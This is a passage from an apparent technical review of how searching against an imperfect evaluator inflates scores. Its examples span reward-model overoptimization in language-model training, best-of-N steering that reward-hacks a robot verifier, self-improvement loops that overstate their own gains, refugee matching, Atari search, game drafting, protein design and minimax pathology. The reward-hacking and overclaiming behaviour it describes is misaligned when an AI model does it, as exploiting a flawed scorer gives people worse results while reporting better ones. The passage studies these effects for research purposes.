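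### True reward against measured reward

The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

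They optimized in two ways, with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. The gold reward R followed a different curve in each case. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first curve, the gold reward initially rises with slope α, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at R = 0.9 when d = 3. That is a KL divergence of 9, which takes about 22,000 candidates by the usual formula.

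Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell off less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The simple form of the optimizer's curse can't explain the fall, because under the variance formula above, the expected true value always rises with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that look less and less like the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues point to errors that depend on the true value, or possibly to heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. These explanations are compatible, since an evaluator that errs most on answers unlike its training data has errors that depend on what it is judging.

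How far one can safely optimize also depends on how much data the proxy learned from, and the 2022 paper found no clear rule for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises it very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the limit rises by only about 41%.

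They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold reward fitted the square root of log M well. For the smallest proxies, that fit was hardly better than with log M itself, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The rule also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But like the 2022 study, this one used a model in place of people, so it can't detect the gold model's own errors.

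### Best-of-N in robot control

In robotics, researchers can check the chosen action against something closer to reality. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues used a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Every few steps, the policy proposed N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

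The researchers built known flaws into the verifier. In one version, its estimates of object positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In two others, its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. A perfect verifier used the same simulator as the robot's actual environment. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each and counted a run as safely completed only if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

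| | Safely completed | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all the tasks, search with a flawed verifier still helped a little. It achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

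Some tasks went much worse. With the over-responsive simulator, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With position errors, safe completion when handing over a can of soda fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and each individual task had only ten runs per setting, so the results show that more search can do harm but not how often it does.

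A task with a frying pan shows regret clearly. With position errors, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from .119 to .196 as N went from 5 to 75, but their true reward stayed close to zero and the robot almost never finished. With the perfect verifier, it finished safely every time, so the policy was proposing good actions that the flawed verifier didn't choose.

Adding a strict safety rule didn't remove the problem. When the program considered only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. More candidates meant more chances for an unsafe one to pass as safe and also score well on progress.

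Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. At the best settings, this raised safe completion by about four percentage points under the two faulty arm simulations, but by only about one with position errors. Relying less on the top score can help when that score is likely to be an overestimate, but choosing too randomly discards useful information in the scores.

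### Gains that were not there

The robot study could measure the overestimate because it had a perfect verifier to compare against. In many practical problems, the only estimate of a choice's value comes from a model much like the one that made the choice.

Refugee resettlement is an example. Agencies decide which city each refugee goes to, and in 2018 Kirk Bansak and others proposed using machine learning to predict where each person is most likely to find work. A program then searches for the overall assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published estimates of the improvement ranged from 22% to 75%, and came from the same kind of model that guided the search.

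Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested that way of estimating gains in a simulation where every assignment of refugees to cities produced the same expected number of jobs. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a score for the city. Every city was filled to capacity, and if two refugees swapped cities, one would gain exactly what the other lost.

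Researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to place 1,000 more in 43 cities. The standard evaluation showed large, stable gains that didn't exist. These were around 60% with the kind of model used in the 2018 proposal, and smaller with other kinds.

Accuracy didn't prevent this because it is an average over past cases, and the search looks for exceptions to that average. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, then drops to zero just before the maximum. Suppose the benefit peaks at 100 when the dose is 99% of the maximum. A straight line fitted to data from all doses has a typical error of only about 6. But the line keeps rising up to the maximum dose, so the program chooses that dose and predicts a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero.

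A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 40% chance of finding work, about 40% do. Even a model that is calibrated on past placements can overestimate the chance of success for the placements that a search selects.

Sample splitting looks more promising. One model, trained on half the data, picks the candidate, and a second model, trained on the other half, estimates its value. This works against random errors, because a candidate that the first model overrates by chance will probably not be overrated by the second. It fails when both models make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, a second straight line fitted to new dose data would also keep rising up to the maximum dose.

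More flexible models have a similar problem, because their designers restrain them from fitting noise. Suppose that nearly all past refugees went to city B and very few to city A. If educated people find work more easily everywhere, the data can hardly show whether education helps everywhere or only in B. A restrained model may attribute part of the effect to each explanation. It will predict employment well, since nearly everyone is in B, but its predictions will wrongly favor sending less educated people to A. A second model trained on other refugees would probably have the same error.

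Bastani and colleagues also surveyed papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. Of 55 papers that used data to choose a policy and reported its benefit, 53 estimated the benefit with a model, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the policy.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't show that the real refugee programme had no benefit. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the real data using a method that needs no predictions. Past placements had been close to random, so some refugees happened to go to the city that the matching program would have chosen. The researchers measured how many of those people found work, giving more weight to placements that were less likely.

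In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and the new method gave 14.2. Bansak and colleagues found no sign that the curse had inflated the original result, perhaps because their models tended to understate the differences between cities. But their 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points, so the original estimate could still be much too high. The reply makes a real benefit more plausible, but it had to use actual outcomes to do so, which supports the case against relying on a model's estimate of its own choices.

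### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate once produces one overestimate, but many systems now select repeatedly. They change their own instructions or code, test the result on a small set of tasks, and keep the change if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) analyses such loops. In the main experiments, language models wrote four new versions of their own instructions each round, and Hu and Tang used 600 separate test questions to measure how good the versions really were.

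Here the noise comes from the small number of test tasks, even though each answer is marked correctly. By Hu and Tang's estimates of how often a rewrite changes answers, the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of about 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 tasks, and about 1 to 3 points with 256. The average overclaim for the best version in a round is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, 1.03 for four versions. With h² = .5, σ = 1.414 and κ = 2.508, the same formula gives the overclaim of 1.77 for the best of 100.

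Keeping only changes that appear to help makes the bias worse when most changes do harm. A rewrite that lowers accuracy by 5 points, tested with a standard error of 5 points, will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the system will record an average gain of about 2.6 points instead of the true 5-point loss. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

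In the main study, the final version's score on the selection tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions when the loop used 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. Using more selection tasks reduced this overestimate but didn't reliably produce better final instructions. The instructions improved on a benchmark that asks models to classify questions, but not on a set of school mathematics problems.

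Most loops reuse the same tasks every round, so a version that got in through a lucky score becomes the standard that later versions have to beat. This may keep out both harmful changes and real improvements, and Hu and Tang couldn't separate the two effects. Stricter rules for accepting changes, including one that required a second test on different tasks, didn't beat the simple rule over whole runs.

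The reported gain was easier to correct. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection, which removed the average bias. A single estimate made this way was still off by about 6 points.

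## How evaluators err on unfamiliar inputs

Search-induced distribution shift is the difference between the inputs an evaluator was trained on and the inputs that search gives it. This problem is separate from the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a model has learned to estimate the value of ordinary flats in one city. A buyer who uses it to find the best bargain among a hundred such flats will probably pick one that the model has overrated, which is called the optimizer's curse. The model's estimate for a castle may be badly wrong because of distribution shift, even if nobody chose the castle for its score. Data from more flat sales would improve the estimates for flats but hardly help with castles.

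The two problems can combine. If the model's errors are much larger for castles than for flats, its ranking of ninety flats and ten castles will often have an overrated castle at the top.

Search can find inputs that are rare or absent in the training data. If the evaluator is less accurate on those inputs, search may choose options that are worse than they look. This is a common argument for pessimism, and each step is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the particular evaluator and search. Measurements from video games and protein design show that it holds in some cases but not others.

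### Atari agents that played worse with search

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added tree search to agents already trained to play Atari games. The agents used Rainbow, which learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and takes the one with the highest value. The search tried every sequence of up to four actions in an exact copy of the game. It added up the points each sequence scored and used the agent's value function to estimate what would come after.

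The search had access to the true future, so it should have raised scores. In many cases, scores fell instead, sometimes to the level of random play.

In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, searching one step ahead led a trained agent to choose the wrong move. The ball was dropping and the right move was left. Without search, the agent gave left the highest value. With search, it gave the state after moving left the lowest score, so it moved right. That low score was reasonable because the agent was about to lose the ball, but the scores for the other states were too high. The agent nearly always moved left in such positions, so its training data contained few examples of what happened after any other move.

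To test this explanation more widely, the researchers measured the Bellman error. This is the gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and an estimate made one step later, which adds the reward received to the estimated value of the next state. Over 200 episodes, the average error for actions the agent wouldn't have chosen was 1.5 times as large as for its own choices in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

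The Bellman error measures consistency, and two estimates can agree while both are wrong. But the search's choices also suggest that unfamiliar states receive inflated scores. A one-step search agreed with the agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choice would have produced 25% agreement in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% in Frostbite, which has 18. The search was therefore avoiding the agent's own actions, as inflated scores would cause it to do.

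Search can favor unfamiliar actions even when their scores are not too high on average. Hallak and colleagues assume that errors average zero everywhere but vary more after unfamiliar actions. In Frostbite, a one-step search compares one leaf that follows the agent's own action with 17 that follow other actions. If those 17 states are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 17 scores will be about 18 points too high on average. The score of the single leaf after the agent's own action has no such upward bias. The overestimate grows with the size of the errors, so it is larger when the actions are unfamiliar.

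The same analysis explains why the drop was worst at a depth of one. In a deeper search, the agent's own action also has many leaves below it, so its best score is inflated too. The value estimate also counts for less relative to the actual points earned during the search.

The researchers' correction subtracts an amount from every branch that starts with an action the agent wouldn't have chosen:

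γ^d · (B_e − B_o)

Here d is the depth and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. B_e is the expected overestimate for the best leaf after the other actions, and B_o is the same for the agent's own action. The program estimates both from Bellman errors that the search already computes.

With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth, and at depth four they were often more than double the original agent's. In Beam Rider they were about five times as high. If the penalty on unfamiliar actions had only blocked the search, it could only have restored the agent's old scores, so the search must also have been finding better moves. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers multiplied the correction by a constant and tried several values. In Asteroids, search worked just as well without the correction.

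The problem also didn't arise in agents that used search throughout training. Their value functions were trained on the states that search led to, as AlphaZero's is.

### Drafting teams without knowing who wins

*Heroes of the Storm* is a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Before each match, the teams hold a draft, taking turns to choose ten characters from a pool of 90 and ban six others. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) built a program that uses MCTS to find good drafts.

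Drafting is part of a game, but searching over drafts has the same difficulty as many problems outside games, because a finished draft doesn't show who wins. A chess program can use the true result when its search reaches checkmate, but every line of a drafting search ends with two complete teams, before the ten players have played the match. The program can only estimate the outcome, and searching further never reaches a result that could correct the estimate.

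The estimate came from a value function trained on 1.94 million drafts by human players. It predicted the winner of new matches about 57% of the time, which is a large edge in a balanced game. A separate network that imitated human players supplied the opponent's choices. The search also required each team to have a healer, a frontline fighter and a hero who attacks from a distance.

To measure how far the search went from its training data, the researchers counted how often people had played each trio of heroes in a team together, using the 3.73 million teams in that data. They called a team rare if any trio appeared fewer than 25 times. About 5% of human teams were rare, compared with 63% of the program's teams, or 72% without the rule about roles.

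The search did go beyond the teams that were common in the data, but not far. In about 70% of its rare teams, people had played the least common trio between 10 and 24 times. Only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that nobody had played. The program also reused a few trios often, and one of them, Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro, accounted for about a third of its rare teams. Even a program that simply picked the available hero with the best win rate produced rare teams 81% of the time.

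### Rare teams were no more overrated

Segan and colleagues then tested the value function on 260,539 later matches. They first predicted each result from the strength of the individual heroes, the map and the players' skill level. The value function's prediction differed from this baseline because it also accounted for how well the heroes worked together. They measured how much of this predicted teamwork effect appeared in the results, expressed as a slope. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted effects were the right size, and a lower slope would mean that they were too large.

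The slope was .92 for rare teams and .87 for common ones, so the value function overestimated the effect of teamwork by roughly the same modest amount for both. Six other measures of rarity gave similar results. Models trained on older data and tested on later matches also didn't overrate rare teams more than common ones. In a mode without drafting, where unusual teams are much more common, the slope was still about the same for both groups, but rare teams won about one percentage point less often than predicted.

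The clearest error was the optimizer's curse. Among the tenth of human teams with the highest predicted teamwork, the value function overestimated the chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points. The overestimate was almost the same for rare and common teams, although the figure for rare teams was much less precise. Avoiding rare teams would therefore not remove this error.

But not every evaluator handles this game well. The researchers also trained separate models, mostly on the later matches, to judge the drafts. Those models overrated the rarest 1% of human teams by an average of 4 points.

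### The cost of avoiding rare teams

Later matches can reveal errors on teams that people chose, but not how the program's teams would have done. To study those teams, the researchers simulated versions of the game using a statistical model fitted to the same data. In each version, every possible team had a known true strength.

When they replaced the value function with these true strengths, the search's win rate rose by an average of 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.6. This increase is the regret caused by the value function's errors. They found no sign that the value function overrated the chosen teams. In a test where they retrained it on simulated results, its scores for those teams were on average 0.6 points too low, with an interval from 1.8 points too low to 0.2 too high.

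This is consistent with the 1.4-point curse among human teams, because the program's teams depended much less on predicted teamwork, so there was less of it to overestimate. Predicted teamwork added about 2 points to their estimated chance of winning, compared with 10 points for the human teams that the value function rated highest.

The researchers then forbade the program to make any pick that would create a rare trio, unless no other pick was possible. In most of the simulated settings, the program lost between 2.2 and 2.7 points under this ban, more than it lost from all the value function's errors. Even a search with perfect knowledge lost 3.0 points under the ban, because many rare teams were good. Stricter limits caused larger losses, such as 5.0 points when every trio had to have appeared at least 100 times.

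The ban would have done at least as much good as harm only if every rare team had been about 4.5 points worse than the value function predicted. Evidence from real matches suggests the extra error on rare human teams is at most about 2 points.

Some of the cost came from imposing the ban on a policy that had never learned to work within it. When the researchers applied the ban during training too, the policy learned better alternatives:

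| Policy | Ban during play | Rare teams | Change in true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 63% | – |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.8% | −2.6 points |
| Trained under the ban | No | 45% | +1.6 points |
| Trained under the ban | Yes | 0.3% | +0.5 points |
| Trained under the ban, with extra search | Yes | 0.3% | +0.8 points |

The last two results are too close to zero to count as gains, but they suggest that a program trained that way can stay near its data with little or no loss.

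Other forms of pessimism did worse. One trained an ensemble of 20 value functions and scored each draft by their average minus one or two standard deviations. This would have steered the search away from rare teams if the 20 models had disagreed strongly about them, but it barely changed the search, and 71% to 72% of teams were still rare. Two standard methods that kept the policy close to human choices did about 19 points worse than search. Such methods steer away from good teams that players have overlooked as strongly as from weak teams that players avoid on purpose.

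The researchers also asked whether experts could check the program's choices. Nine players at Master, a high rank, each judged 240 items. When they compared two machine-made drafts, they agreed with the models exactly half the time, no better than guessing. When one draft resembled human play and the other came from a search, they chose the human-like one in 152 of 215 judgments. This preference is weak evidence against the search, because the experts weren't reliable judges of real matches. They picked the winner in 60% of matches between low-ranked players and did no better than chance at higher levels. Models that saw only the draft were right about 57% of the time on the same matches.

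Segan and colleagues caution that their real matches included only teams chosen by people, who may have good reasons for picking an odd combination. The data are also less informative about the program's teams, even when these are equally rare. When the researchers refitted their statistical model to simulated results, its 90% intervals contained the true strength for 89% to 90% of human teams but only 63% to 89% of the program's teams. The estimated loss from the ban therefore depends on the simulations, and largely on a handful of trios that people had played about a dozen times. The researchers have begun to collect results from matches with recommended teams, which would test the program directly.

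### Proteins with more and more mutations

Protein designers face a similar problem, but they can test some of the search's choices in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape to work. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) studied GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to human antibodies. Earlier experiments had measured how well GB1 binds after nearly every possible change, or mutation, to one or two of its amino acids. The researchers trained models on those measurements, then used the models to design versions with 5 to 50 mutations.

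The study compared four kinds of model. A linear model adds up the separate effects of the mutations. A fully connected network can also learn how mutations change one another's effects. A convolutional network looks for patterns that recur along the protein's amino-acid chain, and a graph network does the same using the protein's three-dimensional structure.

The training data only partly determined these networks' predictions. The researchers trained 100 convolutional networks on the same measurements, changing only the random starting parameters. The networks' predictions were similar for proteins with up to two mutations but spread further apart with each additional mutation, and some became too extreme to be believable. The researchers also combined the networks into two ensembles. One used the median prediction, and a more pessimistic one used the 5th percentile, a score that 95% of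 the networks exceeded.

For each model and number of mutations, a search repeatedly swapped mutations to raise the predicted binding. The researchers then tested nearly 2,000 of the resulting designs in yeast cells to see whether each one reached the cell surface, which usually requires it to fold properly, and whether it could bind to the antibody.

All the models produced some working designs with 5 and 10 mutations, but success fell sharply beyond 10. At those two distances, nearly all the designs from the linear model and the fully connected network bound better than natural GB1, while the individual convolutional and graph networks produced few designs that good. Both ensembles did about as well as the simple models. The pessimistic ensemble also produced the working design with the most mutations, which had 20 and bound weakly.

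An ordinary test on unseen data would have led the researchers to choose the wrong model. When they used the models to find the best binders among 121,174 existing versions with four mutations, the graph network did best and the linear model had the weakest predictions, but this order reversed when they used the models to guide a search.

The models also failed in different ways on designs far from the training data. Designs from the two simple models tended not to reach the cell surface, probably because they didn't fold. The convolutional and graph networks produced designs with as many as 50 mutations that reached the surface but didn't bind. One design with 40 mutations was present on the surface at more than twice the level of natural GB1.

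Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that this error comes from what the training data measured. Most mutations that stop GB1 from binding do so by disrupting its shape, so the networks may have learned more about folding than about binding. Near natural GB1, variants that fold usually also bind. Farther away, a search could find sequences that satisfied the learned rules about folding but did not bind.

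### Sequences optimized for AlphaFold's confidence

AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, also gives each prediction a confidence score. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this score as an evaluator. They started with a random sequence and changed it repeatedly, favouring changes that raised the score for a prediction in which several copies fold and join into a symmetrical ring. After a few hundred steps, the search usually reached a high-confidence prediction.

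When 150 of these protein designs were made in bacteria, almost none dissolved in useful amounts. Proteins that don't dissolve have often folded wrongly and clumped together. None of the few designs that dissolved slightly had both the right size and the expected internal structure.

The researchers then kept the predicted shapes but discarded the sequences. They generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape with ProteinMPNN, a network trained on known proteins to find sequences that suit a given shape (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022, *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*). They used AlphaFold only to check the new sequences.

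| | Original sequences | New sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Produced in large amounts | Almost none | 71 |
| Right size | None clearly | 50 |
| Median yield per litre | 9 mg | 247 mg |

The researchers also used X-rays to determine the structures of seven new proteins, and all seven closely matched the designs. So AlphaFold's predictions had led the search to shapes that real proteins could take. But Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had overfitted the original sequences, raising AlphaFold's confidence with changes that made no physical sense. Consistent with this, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor, gave confident predictions for almost all the new sequences but not for most of the originals.

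Distance from known proteins alone can't explain the difference, because the new sequences kept the same unusual shapes. The new method used AlphaFold to choose among dozens of sequences, while the original search optimized each sequence over hundreds of evaluations. But the new sequences also came from a network trained on real proteins, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of lighter optimization from that of a better source of candidates.

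### How well the same scores work as filters

Protein designers still use these confidence scores to decide which designs to test. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin, 2026) checked how well this works on designs from 11 earlier studies, none of which had used these networks. The researchers collected 614 designs but left out 44 with known structures when they compared the scores.

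The best score ranked a randomly chosen successful design above a randomly chosen failed one 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the worst score and 50% for guessing. Keeping only the half of the designs with the highest confidence raised the success rate from 39% to 57%, but many failures still scored higher than successes. No single cutoff worked for every kind of shape, and combining the scores gave no significant improvement over the best one.

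The score also depends on what AlphaFold receives besides the protein's own sequence, which is normally the sequences of its natural relatives. Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026), in *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, took 50 natural proteins and replaced some of their amino acids at random. More than a handful of random changes usually stop a protein from folding. Yet with 30% of the amino acids replaced, over 60% of the sequences still passed a common filter, which requires a confident prediction close to the intended shape.

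In this case, the evaluator overrated bad designs because they resembled natural proteins. The natural relatives were such strong evidence for the right shape that AlphaFold predicted it even for a sequence that probably couldn't fold. Without the relatives, AlphaFold rejected nearly all sequences with 20% or more of their amino acids replaced, but it also failed on many real proteins, including almost all natural ones longer than about 150 amino acids. Designers therefore have to choose between a filter that accepts too many bad designs and one that rejects too many good ones.

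Korbeld and colleagues also warn against rewarding a design network for passing this filter. The network might learn to produce more sequences that pass it but don't fold, which would make the filter less useful as a check.

### What decides whether distance matters

An evaluator can judge an unfamiliar combination well if it has learned enough about the parts and how they combine. A trio of heroes may be rare even if each pair within it is common, and Segan and colleagues think their value function could use what it had learned about pairs. The linear GB1 model's training data covered every mutation separately, and adding up the effects worked well for up to ten mutations.

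Evaluators can handle unfamiliar inputs only as far as the same rules continue to apply. Adding up the effects of mutations was no longer good enough by 20 mutations. In the drafting program's teams, people had played nearly all of the trios at least once. Another method in the same study chose much less familiar teams, and 28% of them contained a trio that nobody had played. The researchers think that banning rare teams is more likely to help when a program chooses teams that unfamiliar.

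How hard the search optimizes also matters, especially when it can exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Segan and colleagues showed this by deliberately introducing a common mistake into their value function, which used statistics such as how often two heroes win together. In the flawed version, these statistics included the result of the match the model was learning to predict. The model learned to give them too much weight and became overconfident about new matches.

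They then trained drafting policies with 200 or 800 simulations per move. With the flawed value function, the extra search lowered the win rate estimated by independent models from 68.6% to 60.7% and raised the share of badly built teams, such as those without a healer, from 27% to 75%. With a sound value function trained on the same matches, more search slightly improved the estimated win rate, and only 3% to 4% of teams were badly built.

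An ensemble gave little protection against this flaw. Four networks trained on the same faulty statistics made similar mistakes, so they hardly disagreed about the drafts the search chose. Lowering the score where they disagreed raised the estimated win rate by at most 1.2 points, which left it below the rate the search achieved with sound statistics.

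## When deeper search corrects an evaluator and when it does not

A common defence of search with an imperfect evaluator is that enough search removes the effect of the evaluator's errors. When a chess program follows a line of play to checkmate, the true result replaces the evaluator's estimate. If the program followed every line to the end of the game, it would choose its move from true results alone.

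Search corrects an evaluator's errors if it runs long enough. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2006 proof that the most widely used form of MCTS eventually finds the best move. But the argument assumes that the program has the exact rules, that lines of play end in results it can recognise, and that it has enough computation to reach them. MuZero doesn't search with exact rules, and a search over hero drafts never reaches a result.

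Chess and Go have exact rules and clear results, but no computer can search them completely. Chess has about 35 available moves per turn and about 80 turns per game, which gives more than 10^120 lines of play. A search of ten million positions can cover every continuation only four moves deep. Go has about 250 available moves per turn, so the same search can cover every continuation only two moves deep.

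Programs search much deeper along a few promising lines, but they use the policy and the evaluator to choose those lines. If the evaluator wrongly scores a line as hopeless, the search may not follow it far enough to reveal the mistake. According to a 2007 result that Nguyen and Ramanujan also cite, the worst-case time for MCTS grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### How looking further ahead can make choices worse

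In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently found games in which minimax search that stopped before the end of the game consistently chose worse moves when it looked further ahead. This effect is called *lookahead pathology*. In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) trace it to the way errors pass up the tree, which a small example can show.

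Suppose each player always has two moves, every position is a win for one side, and the evaluator misjudges each position independently with 10% probability. The program can choose move A, which wins, or move B, which loses. If it looks one move ahead, it scores the positions after A and B and picks the move with the better score, tossing a coin if the scores are equal. Its chance of choosing wrongly is the average of the error rates for A and B, so it chooses correctly 90% of the time.

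Now suppose the program looks two moves ahead. Since A wins, the program is still winning after either of the opponent's replies. But minimax assumes the opponent will choose the best reply, so A looks like a loss if the evaluator misjudges either position. The chance of that is 1 − .9² = 19%. Suppose only one of the replies to B beats the program. B then looks like a win only if the evaluator misjudges the position after that reply and scores the other correctly. The chance of that is .1 × .9 = 9%. The average of 19% and 9% is 14%, so the program now chooses correctly only 86% of the time.

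If every won position deeper in the tree also has exactly one winning move, the decline continues:

| Moves looked ahead | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |

As the search goes deeper, the choice approaches a coin toss, as *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* also reports for the basic model of such games. But if the game ended on the seventh move, looking one move further would raise accuracy from 67% to 100%, because the search would then use true results. The washing-out argument holds for the complete tree, but a deeper partial search can still reduce accuracy.

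Deeper search does harm in positions where every move loses. A single overrated move is enough to make such a position look like a win, much as the optimizer's curse inflates the best of several scores. Zuckerman and colleagues calculate that, when there are two moves and both lose, searching one move further raises the error from 10% to 19%. It lowers the error to 9% if one of the moves wins and to 1% if both do. They argue that any game that either side can win contains some positions where deeper search does harm. Their program estimates the error along with each score and stops searching deeper where that would increase the error. In their tests, it chose better moves than ordinary minimax.

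Deeper search also works better when the game can end at many levels of the tree. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. The program showed pathology with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports a mathematical analysis in which pathology also disappears once the chance that any given position ends the game passes a certain threshold.

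### Why it is uncommon in chess

Deeper search made chess programs much stronger, so real games must differ from the example. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues used simulated games to study three properties that affect pathology.

One factor is the number of moves available at each turn, called the branching factor. If a position has ten losing moves instead of two, the chance that at least one looks like a win rises from 19% to 65%. Nau had already proved that, for evaluators with certain properties, pathology occurs in any game with a high enough constant branching factor.

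Another factor is how similar nearby positions are. In the example, suppose B loses whichever of the two replies the opponent chooses. The evaluator would have to misjudge both replies to make B look good, which happens only 1% of the time. The program would then choose correctly 90% of the time, and the second move of lookahead would do no harm. Nearby positions in chess are often similar in this way, since a player who is a queen ahead will still be winning after most moves.

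The last factor is how finely the evaluator grades positions. An evaluator that scores every position as either a win or a loss often gives several moves the same score, and any mistake reverses the score. With finer grades, a small error is less likely to change which move looks best. Nau and colleagues found the most pathology with many moves per turn, little similarity and coarse grades.

Pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, also occurs in real games, although usually only in some positions. Zuckerman and colleagues report that deeper search helped overall in the chess endgames they tested but hurt in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. It hurt in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. A modified version of kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, showed pathology throughout when it had enough available moves per turn.

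*Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) gives a simpler explanation for the success of deep search. It shows that pathology disappears if evaluations become accurate enough as the search goes deeper, even if the game tree has no special properties. In the example, the second move of lookahead would help if the evaluator's error fell from 10% to below about 7% one move deeper. This seems plausible in a game whose positions become easier to evaluate near the end, but there is less reason to expect it when search takes an evaluator further and further from its training data.

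The 8-puzzle result shows that pathology doesn't require an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* calls pathology a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program looks for a short route. Zuckerman and colleagues mention a study that found some degree of pathology in over 90% of the pathfinding problems it considered.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether averaging protects MCTS from lookahead pathology, using synthetic games where every position is a win for one side or the other. In a won position, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1, every won position has exactly one right move, as in the worked example.

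In many chess positions, almost any move other than the best one changes the result. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions and judged them with deep Stockfish searches. In about 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result.

They generated 500 synthetic games for each setting, drew the leaf scores from the range that Stockfish gives real positions, and ran MCTS with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more simulations led to worse choices with every exploration constant, branching factor and evaluator they tried. The effect was clearest at 0.9 when the branching factor and exploration constant were large, and it almost disappeared at 0.5.

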